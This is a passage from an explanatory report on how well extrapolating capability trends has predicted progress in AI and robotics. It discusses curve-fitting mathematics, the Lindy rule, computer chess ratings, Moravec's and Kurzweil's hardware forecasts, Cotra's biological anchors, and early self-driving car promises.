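# Will the trend continue? The record of extrapolating capability gains in AI and robotics

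## What a trend argument says and how to test it

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the curve that fits its past values. Demographers extrapolate birth rates, and energy agencies extrapolate the spread of solar panels. In artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, forecasters have extrapolated the speed of computer chips, the playing strength of chess programs, the amount of computation used to train a model and, most recently, the length of the tasks that a model can finish alone. A government that expects the pace of the last few years to hold until 2030 will write different laws from one that expects it to slow next year. These forecasts also affect decisions about whether to build a data centre or what to study.

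The quantity on the graph is rarely what people want to know about. Forecasters were interested in chip speed because they took it as a clue to when machines would think as well as people do. In this report, the measure is the quantity plotted, and the target is the ability or event being forecast, such as a driverless car or software that can do a researcher's job.

### The steps of the argument

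Spelled out, a trend argument runs like this:

1. A measure has grown in a regular way.
2. The causes of that growth will persist.
3. The measure will therefore reach level L by date D.
4. Level L implies the target.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. The regularity may be an accident of the data, because many curves can fit five points closely, and whoever drew the graph chose the starting year, the test and the systems to include.

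A trend can continue after one of its causes is exhausted if another takes its place, so a forecaster also has to ask what could replace it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI forecasting, uses the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Engineers raised the record through three or four generations of engine, improving each until it reached its limits and then replacing it with a better one. The record kept rising after propellers reached their limit, but it has since stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next kind of engine.

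The predicted date can be wrong even when the growth continues. Suppose a measure doubles every year and must grow a thousandfold to reach L, which takes about ten years. If the level needed is actually eight times higher than L, the date slips by three years, since eight is three doublings. If each doubling takes eighteen months instead of twelve, the date slips by five years. An eightfold error in the level therefore moves the date less than a 50% error in the doubling time.

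A measure may also reach the predicted level without AI having gained the capability it is meant to track. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a much-cited graph of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it has an even chance of completing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data and examines how useful the horizons are as a measure of capability. A horizon describes performance on one suite of tasks. More points on the same graph will not show whether a model with an eight-hour horizon on that suite could do an eight-hour day of somebody's job.

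The argument works only if all four of its steps hold, so doubts about each step compound. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the argument has a 41% chance of working. The chance of reaching the target may be higher, because it could also be reached in a way the argument doesn't cover.

### Exponential and logistic curves

Most trend arguments about AI assume exponential growth, in which a quantity grows at each moment in proportion to its present size. If it starts at y₀ and has growth rate k, then after time t it stands at

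y(t) = y₀ · e^(kt)

The doubling time d is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k, so the same curve can be written as y₀ · 2^(t/d). On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, exponential growth appears as a straight line that can be extended with a ruler.

Nothing in the physical world grows like that for ever, and the usual model for growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid for its S shape. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from its differential equation. With C for the ceiling, it reads

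y′(t) = k · (1 − y/C) · y

While y is small compared with C, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost exactly the one for exponential growth. As y nears C the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. The solution is

y(t) = C / (1 + (C/y₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

and the curve passes from speeding up to slowing down, at what mathematicians call its inflection point, when y reaches half the ceiling.

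A small example shows the problem for forecasters. Three quantities start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, which would double them every period if they had no ceiling. The first has no ceiling, the second has a ceiling of 1,000, and the third has a ceiling of 100.

| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
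| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, even the lowest ceiling reduces the quantity by only about 7%. A modest measurement error or a slightly longer doubling time in the fitted curve would hide that difference. By the tenth period, the quantity with no ceiling is eleven times the one with a ceiling of 100. Early data therefore barely constrain the ceiling, even though it determines nearly all of the long-run outcome.

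Better measurement does not always help. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half the ceiling and then slow. Even infinitely many perfect observations made before the slowdown could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. Real processes can behave similarly. The first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts, and if they differ enough from everybody else, their purchases carry no information about where the market will saturate.

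People fit sigmoids to young trends anyway, and they tend to place the inflection point too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it until the real inflection occurred. They find the same error in real forecasts. Since M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, many authors have predicted an imminent peak, while production has continued to increase. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 put the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in late October of that year and total infections at 14.12 million. By September 2021 the number of infections was at least ten times as high.

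Alexander's essay accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids but objects to using this as a reason to expect the bend now. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates were about to ease, but the rates have mostly kept falling at the old pace. South Korea's may have levelled off last year, but Colombia's and Chile's have not. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's leading example is a logistic fit to METR's data from early 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which projected that AI capabilities would plateau in the near future.

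These examples are useful warnings, but Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong, and gives no count of the times someone correctly predicted that a trend would bend. The mathematics doesn't favour optimists about growth either, because data too early to show a low ceiling are also too early to rule one out. The curve alone gives no grounds for claiming that it is about to flatten, and hardly better grounds for claiming that it will reach L, so either claim needs other evidence.

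### Reference classes and the outside view

One way to test a trend argument is to look at how similar cases turned out. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) drew a distinction that forecasters still use between singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty. A builder who plans from the details of one building sees that each possible delay is unlikely but misses that at least one will probably happen. They recommended an "external approach", which in this case means asking how long such projects usually take.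 Later writers call this the outside view and the set of past cases a reference class.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo illustrate this point in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) with a story about Kahneman's own misjudgment, reprinted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would have a complete draft in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but had not connected this knowledge to the estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

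Forecasters can combine the outside view with their own judgment. Kahneman and Tversky proposed weighting the judgment by how well such judgments have done before. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but books in its class sell 4,000 on average. Given two manuscripts, the editor can tell which will sell more 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that 80% into a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. They then add 60% of the 8,000-copy difference to the class average, which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. Doing the same for an AI trend requires knowing how earlier extrapolations turned out, which is a good reason to study their record.

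The method depends on the choice of class. The novel could be grouped with books by the same author, books on the same subject or hardback novels in general, and these may have very different sales. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives a reliable distribution of outcomes but includes unlike things, while a narrow one contains close relatives but too few of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach described it, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in 2007. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The future of AI is an individual case, and today's boom could be grouped with railway manias, earlier waves of AI research or the steady improvement of computer chips.

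People also use the phrase "outside view" loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) lists the things people did under that name, including trend extrapolation, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. This matters here because someone who extends a line on a graph and calls it an outside view can gain the credibility of reference class forecasting without having done it. One trend, however smooth, is a single case. The corresponding reference class would be many trends that looked equally smooth at the same age, together with what happened to them afterwards.

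### The Lindy rule

A forecaster who has neither a model of the causes nor a usable reference class can still apply a rule for guessing how long something will last from its age alone. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it Lindy's Law in 1982, after an anecdote about the careers of comedians, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument for it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

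Gott's argument starts from the assumption that the observer has not turned up at a special time. Let T be the age of a process and N its whole lifetime, which nobody knows yet. If the observer arrives at a random moment, the fraction T/N is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is no greater than some number x is just x. Now, the process will last at least t more if N is at least T + t. That is the same as saying that T/N is no greater than T/(T + t). So

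chance of lasting at least t more = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the chance is one half, so the median guess is that a process will last as long again as it already has. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts that Gott first reasoned this way in front of the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He gave it an even chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell after 20.

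In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord derives almost the same rule in a different way. He assumes that a process has a constant but unknown risk of ending, and that every value up to some maximum is equally plausible. Long survival is evidence that the risk is small, so the estimate of the remaining time grows with age, even if the process has not become any sturdier.

Alexander applied the rule to AI. The "scaling era", in which developers improved models mainly by making them larger, is often dated from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. Under the rule, it had a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. Alexander adds that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The distribution has no finite mean, because very long lifetimes are not improbable enough. Ord shows that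 a rule that makes the *mean* remaining life equal to the age requires a different distribution, in which the chance of survival falls with the square of the total lifetime. The chance of an end within two years would then be 40% rather than 22%.

Everything also depends on when the clock starts, and AI offers several candidates.

| Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
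|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name | 70 years | 3% | 70 years |
| 2012, when a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 12.5% | 14 years |
| 2019, the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2024, the first models trained to reason at length before answering | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |

Each row describes a different process. AI has existed as a research field since 1956, but it went through long slumps, so its whole history isn't one steady trend. Choosing a start date means deciding what kind of process is continuing, which is a smaller version of the reference class problem.

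Even with the start date fixed, the rule gives a wide range. If the trend began in 2019, the middle half of the distribution for the time remaining runs from two years and four months to 21 years. A measure that doubles annually would grow by a further factor of five in the shorter time and two million in the longer, so forecasting whether it will reach L takes more than this rule.

The main objection is that a forecaster who uses Gott's formula ignores what is known about causes. The physicist Carlton Caves has pressed this objection hardest. He imagines meeting a woman at her fiftieth birthday party. Gott's formula gives her an even chance of passing 100 and one chance in three of passing 150. Caves (2008), in a sequel under the same title, argues that the formula holds for a known age only if the forecaster begins with no idea of any relevant time scale. To make the point, Caves had collected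 the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. All six dogs died before reaching twice their age, so Caves would have won every bet.

Gott (2007) replies in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* with tests on things chosen without regard to age. Of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the 1993 paper appeared, about 94% left office within the formula's 95% range, and the Broadway and off-Broadway shows then running did as well or better. But Ord observes that a guess can be right as often as claimed and still be a poor guess. Predicting that each person will live as long again as they already have will be too high half the time and too low half the time, and usually wrong by decades. Gott agrees that better information gives tighter ranges.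 When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the formula used only that time in office and gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. The constitution and the record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796, and Clinton left after 2,795 more days.

Gott also advises against using the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. AI may present a similar problem. Most people began asking how long the trend would last because it had recently become spectacular, so they weren't asking at a random moment.

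AI progress has identifiable time scales. Data centres take a known time to build, and their costs can outgrow the budgets of the companies paying for them. Alexander grants this and offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust all detailed models. He asks anyone who is sure that the trend will stop short of some level to either model the causes or explain why the Lindy figure does not apply. That seems fair, so long as people who are sure that the trend will not stop face the same demand. A 22% chance of ending within two years means that the trend will probably last longer than that, but the chance that it won't is too high to ignore.

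### Three questions for every case

Past extrapolations are worth examining one by one because they can supply what the curve alone cannot. Three questions make the cases comparable.

A description of what people measured should include the unit, the years covered and who chose them, and it should distinguish the measure from the target.

A usable forecast names a level of capability and a date, or at least a probability, and someone must have written it down before the outcome was known. A prediction of "soon" does not count, and neither does a curve that its author redrew afterwards.

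Testing a trend argument requires checking separately whether the measure stayed on trend and whether the predicted ability appeared. The trend may hold for decades without the ability appearing, and the ability may also appear early, after the trend has broken.

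## Computer chess and brain-sized computers: forecasts from faster hardware

Computation became steadily cheaper throughout the twentieth century. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. AI forecasters have mostly used a related measure, price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys.

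Two groups based their forecasts on cheaper computation. Chess programmers could measure how much stronger a program became on a faster machine, so they had evidence linking hardware to ability. Writers who compared computers with brains estimated when a computer would match the brain's processing power and assumed, without a similar measurement, that humanlike ability would follow.

### A champion within ten years

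The most famous forecast about computer chess was made in 1957, before there was a trend to extrapolate. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the lecture that contained these predictions. As evidence, Simon and Newell cited "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" and a handful of programs: one that found proofs of mathematical theorems, one that learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that played decent checkers, and several that played rudimentary chess. They warned that there were still very few successful examples.

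Simon and Newell were therefore extrapolating the pace of a very young research field, with no measure of playing strength. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a colleague of Simon's had read the papers on the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The forecast is easy to score because it named a level and a date, and it was 30 years too early.

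In a 1998 e-mail exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again. A computer had become strong enough at chess, but it took four times as long as he had predicted. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) lists the lecture among the early forecasts that support the field's reputation for over-optimism.

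### Ratings and search speed

Later forecasters had a scale. The Elo system gives each chess player a number and converts the difference between two players, x, into the share of points that the stronger should score:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50%. A rating lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2200 as master level and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster, and notes that only 11 people had passed 2800 at the time. The scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. A program that gains 44 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 29% a year.

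Most of the early ratings below come from Hans Berliner's *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988). Berliner led the team that built Hitech, a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University. The figures for 1979 and 1990 come from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), an account of the rival machine Deep Thought.

| Date | Program | US rating |
|---|---|---|
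| 1966–67 | MacHack VI | about 1440 |
| 1970s | Chess 4.x, early versions | about 1600 |
| 1977 | Chess 4.6 | about 1900 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x, later version | just over 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 |
| October 1985 | Hitech | 2233 |
| December 1985 | Hitech | 2301 |
| July 1986 | Hitech | 2359 |
| July 1988 | Hitech | 2405 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 |

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, drew a longer version of this line. His chart, *Figure from ROBOT* (1998), begins at 800 in 1956. The research group AI Impacts could find no source for the chart's early values, but used the figure anyway in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) for lack of a better one.

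Programmers also knew why the line rose. A chess program searches through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on. It then scores the final positions and works backwards to the best first move. Each further half-move, or ply, multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning cuts that factor to about six, because once the program finds a reply that shows a move is bad, it can skip the other replies to that move.

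Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who built Belle, measured the value of an extra ply in the late 1970s by playing Belle against itself. In one series of 20 games, a copy that searched four plies beat a copy that searched three by 16 points to 4, which the Elo formula converts to a rating gap of about 240 points. Regan summarises the gain across Thompson's matches as a steady 200 rating points per ply, though a later experiment found diminishing returns beyond seven plies.

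If a ply needs six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings, these figures imply that each doubling adds some 77 points. Moravec's chart gives a similar rate over a much longer period. The number of move sequences searched grew ten-millionfold, or 23 doublings, while ability rose by 1,900 points, which is 82 points per doubling. Some of that rise came from better programs, so the second figure overstates the contribution of hardware.

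### The forecast from 1985

A forecaster in October 1985 who fitted a straight line to the five ratings with clear dates (1440, 1900, 2000, 2203 and 2233) would have found a rise of 44 points a year. The line would have reached 2700 (roughly the champion's rating in 1985) in 1995, 2785 (the former champion Bobby Fischer's peak) in 1997, and 2850 (about the highest Garry Kasparov ever attained) in 1999. Kasparov lost to a computer in May 1997.

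The predicted date depends more on the choice of data than on the choice of target rating. A forecaster who used only the two latest ratings, for Belle and Hitech, would have found a gain of about 13 points a year and predicted that computers would reach the target in the late 2020s. Hitech then gained 68 points in two months.

Few people extrapolated the gains in computer chess. In 1984, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Four years later, Berliner estimated the average gain at 45 points a year and concluded that, if the rate held, a computer would be world champion by 1998. He added that progress had not always been continuous and that strong players would keep finding weaknesses. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the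 same date in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.

Forecasts based on plans for a particular machine did worse. Hsu and colleagues expected Deep Thought's successor to play its first game in 1992, search a billion positions a second and quite possibly beat Kasparov. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) quotes Jim Adams, of a computing society, who predicted that the champion would lose within four years. The machine arrived late and was slower than planned. Like Kahneman's curriculum team, the engineers knew their project in detail but underestimated how long it would take.

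| Forecast | Hardware | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: champion by 1967 | No forecast | 30 years late |
| Berliner, 1988: champion by 1998 | No forecast | On time, in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: champion by 1998 | Computing power kept growing, as assumed | On time, in 1997 |
| Adams, 1990: champion by 1994 | No forecast | Three years late |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: a machine due in 1992 might suffice | A fifth of the planned speed, five years late | Five years late |

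### Deep Blue

IBM hired three of Deep Thought's designers, and there they built Deep Blue, which first played Kasparov in 1996. The match was tied after four games, but Deep Blue lost the last two. It won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the winning machine used 480 special-purpose chips, which together examined 200 million positions a second.

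That was about 270 times Deep Thought's speed, or eight doublings. At 200 points per ply, the extra speed should have raised the program's rating from 2552 to nearly 3200. A narrow win against a player rated about 2800 suggests a rating nearer 2860. Regan estimated Deep Blue's strength from the quality of its moves and got 2850, give or take 190. The ratings come from slightly different scales and six games are a small sample, but each doubling seems to have added only about half as many points as before.

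Yet 300 points in seven years is 43 points a year, almost exactly the old trend. Ratings kept rising at that rate because IBM doubled the machine's speed every ten or eleven months, faster than chips were improving. A forecaster who looked only at the ratings would not have seen that each point was taking a larger increase in speed than before.

Speed was also only part of the improvement. Simon and Toshinori Munakata noted in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled between the two matches, which adds a fraction of a ply. They credited most of the change in its play to better chess knowledge. Hsu agreed that speed alone had not been enough in 1996, when Kasparov found and exploited the machine's weaknesses. Hsu's team made the chips' evaluation of positions adjustable and changed it between games in the rematch.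 Deep Blue's result fell between two earlier forecasts. By 1990 Berliner had come to doubt that deeper search without more knowledge would produce a champion in any foreseeable time, while Deep Thought's designers projected that deeper search would bring a rating of 3400.

A program can also win a match before it is the better player. *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) compared extrapolations from search speed and from yearly gains, and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov. AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2006, when a program's rating on the Swedish computer chess list first exceeded the highest human rating on record. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006. However, the list rates programs largely by their games against one another, and Regan's estimates from move quality flatten above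 3000.

### Why chess strength stayed in chess

Deep Blue could only play chess, though many people had expected a champion program to be intelligent in other ways because chess had long been seen as a test of intellect. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that Deep Blue's specialized chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for chess. As a general-purpose computer, it ran at about 1,000 MIPS.

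The method worked because both players see the whole position, the rules define every legal move, and checkmate is unambiguous. A program can therefore search millions of possible continuations without learning anything about the world. In 1957, Simon and Newell had distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging a school system, where the goal is vague and not numerical. Faster search does not help a program that cannot list the options or recognise a good result.

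Simon and Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's designers had packed an enormous amount of knowledge into a very small domain, far more for its size than in a typical AI application. Nobody could do that by hand for medicine or housework, and Simon and Munakata recommended programs that learn patterns for themselves. Thompson had already written in a *Preface* (1990) that chess had failed as AI's fruit fly, the simple case from which researchers hoped to learn general lessons. He hoped the board game Go would serve better.

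The chess forecasts were good because they predicted only chess performance. The same curve was almost no help in predicting any other ability, even though the hardware behind it was improving for everybody.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec wanted to forecast all of human ability, so he needed a conversion between nerve tissue and computing. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. The calculation in Moravec's 1998 article has three steps:

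1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
2. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

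The forecast is most likely to fail at the third step, which assumes that programmers can imitate memory, language and planning with as little computing power per cubic centimetre of brain tissue as they need for edge detection. This step also leaves out the work of finding the programs.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue matched Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that estimated power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and one three-thousandth would have sounded just as plausible if Deep Blue had needed a hundred times less power. Deep Blue was also two and a half times as powerful by Hsu's own figures as by Moravec's. And the power needed to play like a champion kept falling as software improved. Regan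 estimated that by 2009 a program on a phone was playing at about Deep Blue's level.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounted how his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen. In the 1970s he put it at 1 trillion operations per second and thought a crash programme like Apollo could supply that in about ten years. For the book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In 1998 he scaled by volume and got 100 trillion. The hundredfold rise amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or only about ten years if price-performance doubles every 18 months.

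### Affordable brains and animal robots

Moravec forecast in 1988 that a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he forecast that home computers, at around $1,000, would reach 100 trillion before 2030. He based the dates on a century of growth in the computation available at a given cost, which had risen a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The doubling time had since shrunk from two years to about one.

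The forecast date depends on which doubling time continues. A desktop machine of 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, almost 18 doublings short of the goal. Doubling every year would close the gap by 2016, doubling every 18 months by about 2024, and doubling every two years by 2033. Engineers had repeatedly warned that miniaturisation was about to end, but Moravec answered that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, just before chip progress sped up.

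He was about right. The RTX 5090, a graphics card Nvidia released in January 2025, can perform about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Its list price of $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. The card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical calculations, and a home computer's main processor is still far slower. But running a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections adjust during training, consists largely of such calculations.

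Moravec did not expect ability to wait for the last doubling. The book *Robot* (1998) set out four generations of general-purpose robots, each with the computing power of a different animal:

| Date | Computing power | Comparison | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does varied chores from fixed programs |
| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns on the job from success and failure |
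| 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a model of the world |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons |

Computers became powerful enough for the first two generations of robots on schedule, but the robots did not appear on time. Moravec's *Robots, After All* (2003) described machines capable of autonomous manual work as "finally" within reach. In 2010 the robots in people's homes were mostly vacuum cleaners, and in 2020 nobody could buy one that learned new chores by trial and error.

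Moravec also got the order wrong. By late 2026 AI systems could reason through research mathematics and long programming tasks, which he had expected from the fourth generation of robots, while robots remained well behind people at everyday manual work. He had observed that perception and movement are harder for computers than reasoning, now called Moravec's paradox. But if computing power had determined progress, robots with the abilities of a mouse should still have come before AI systems that could do research mathematics.

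Kurzweil gave earlier dates and a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put it at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2019. He argued from what he called the law of accelerating returns that another technology would take over when chips reached their limits. A critical review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Kurzweil had invented this law himself. Consumer hardware in 2019 was at least a hundred times slower than he had predicted. He still keeps to his date of 2029 for human-level intelligence, most recently in *The Singularity is Nearer*.

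### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer with the brain's processing power still needs a program. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to find one in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra started from an estimate that matching the brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, but used it to estimate how many operations it would take to *train* a model of that size.

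Cotra drew several estimates of the computation needed for training, called anchors, from biology and machine learning. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. The estimates in between were based on the size of the human genome and on how neural networks' need for data grows with their size. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected when somebody could afford the training, given cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets.

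The median was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and such AI might need less training.

The report made explicit an assumption that Moravec had left out, but its lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or 56 doublings. Even if the computation that developers could afford doubled every year, choosing the highest anchor instead of the lowest would delay the forecast date by 56 years. The forecast therefore depended heavily on Cotra's judgment about how to weight the anchors, which the hardware trend only converted into a date.

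### The score in 2026

| Forecast | Hardware | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations per second for $10,000 by 2020–2030; robots that match human perception and movement by about 2038 | Early: a $699 graphics card passed it in 2017 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: 100 trillion for about $1,000 before 2030; human-level robots by 2040 | Reached in 2025, on graphics cards | Open; reasoning is ahead of the timetable, manual skill behind |
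| Moravec, 1998: lizard robots by 2010, mouse robots by 2020 | Both on time | Both missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a brain's power for $1,000 in 2019; human-level intelligence by 2029 | Missed by a factor of at least 100 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020: even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, later 2040 | Set no single hardware target | Open |

Moravec's defenders can cite his explanation for AI's slow progress as well as his good hardware date. He argued that AI had stagnated because its researchers were stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a period that included the funding slumps known as AI winters. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled him joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". AI's gains since 2012 have come largely from training neural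 networks with far more computation, which fits Moravec's explanation better than McCarthy's.

He also anticipated how developers would use the hardware. In the 1998 article he imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, that would learn from big collections of examples. The manufacturer would then copy the results into each robot. For human-level robots, the factory computer would perform 10^17 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. Outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4 are about seven times that.

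But he never turned this idea into a forecast. He based his dates on the computing power needed to *run* a brain-sized program, and his calculation didn't cover which method would produce the program or how much computation that method would use. IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer exceeded 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, but nobody knew how to make it hold a conversation. If symbolic logic or brain scanning had succeeded instead of neural networks, the same hardware curve would have seemed to predict that success equally well.

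That reply seems right about the dates, but hardware still mattered. Moravec had good reason to expect little from 1-MIPS machines, and his curve gave a sensible estimate of when that constraint would ease. Chess programmers could also predict performance, because they already had a method that made programs stronger on faster machines and had measured the gain before they extrapolated it. Nobody had made such a measurement for intelligence in general, so the price of computation could not show whether the ability would follow sufficient hardware by five years or fifty.

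## Self-driving cars since 2004

Unlike Moravec, developers of self-driving cars could measure the ability itself, by recording how far a car drove before it failed. That distance grew enormously after 2004, and between 2015 and 2019 carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars by about 2020. People in some American cities can now hail one, but the service came years late and is more limited than most of the companies had promised.

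### From the desert to the first promises

The public record begins with a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in March 2004. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along 142 miles of desert track. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. For the last race, in November 2007, DARPA built a mock city on a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course of about 60 miles.

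Between the two desert races, the best distance rose eighteenfold in nineteen months, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, a car would have covered 92 million miles by early 2013, roughly the distance Americans drive for each death on their roads. This extrapolation is misleading because finishing an empty course once is very different from driving in traffic for years without killing anyone. Many later promises relied on a milder form of the same mistake.

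Google hired several veterans of the races in 2009. The team set itself ten 100-mile routes in California and completed them all in under two years. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have the technology within five years. Other companies soon announced their own dates.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
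| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels in service by 2021 | Abandoned |
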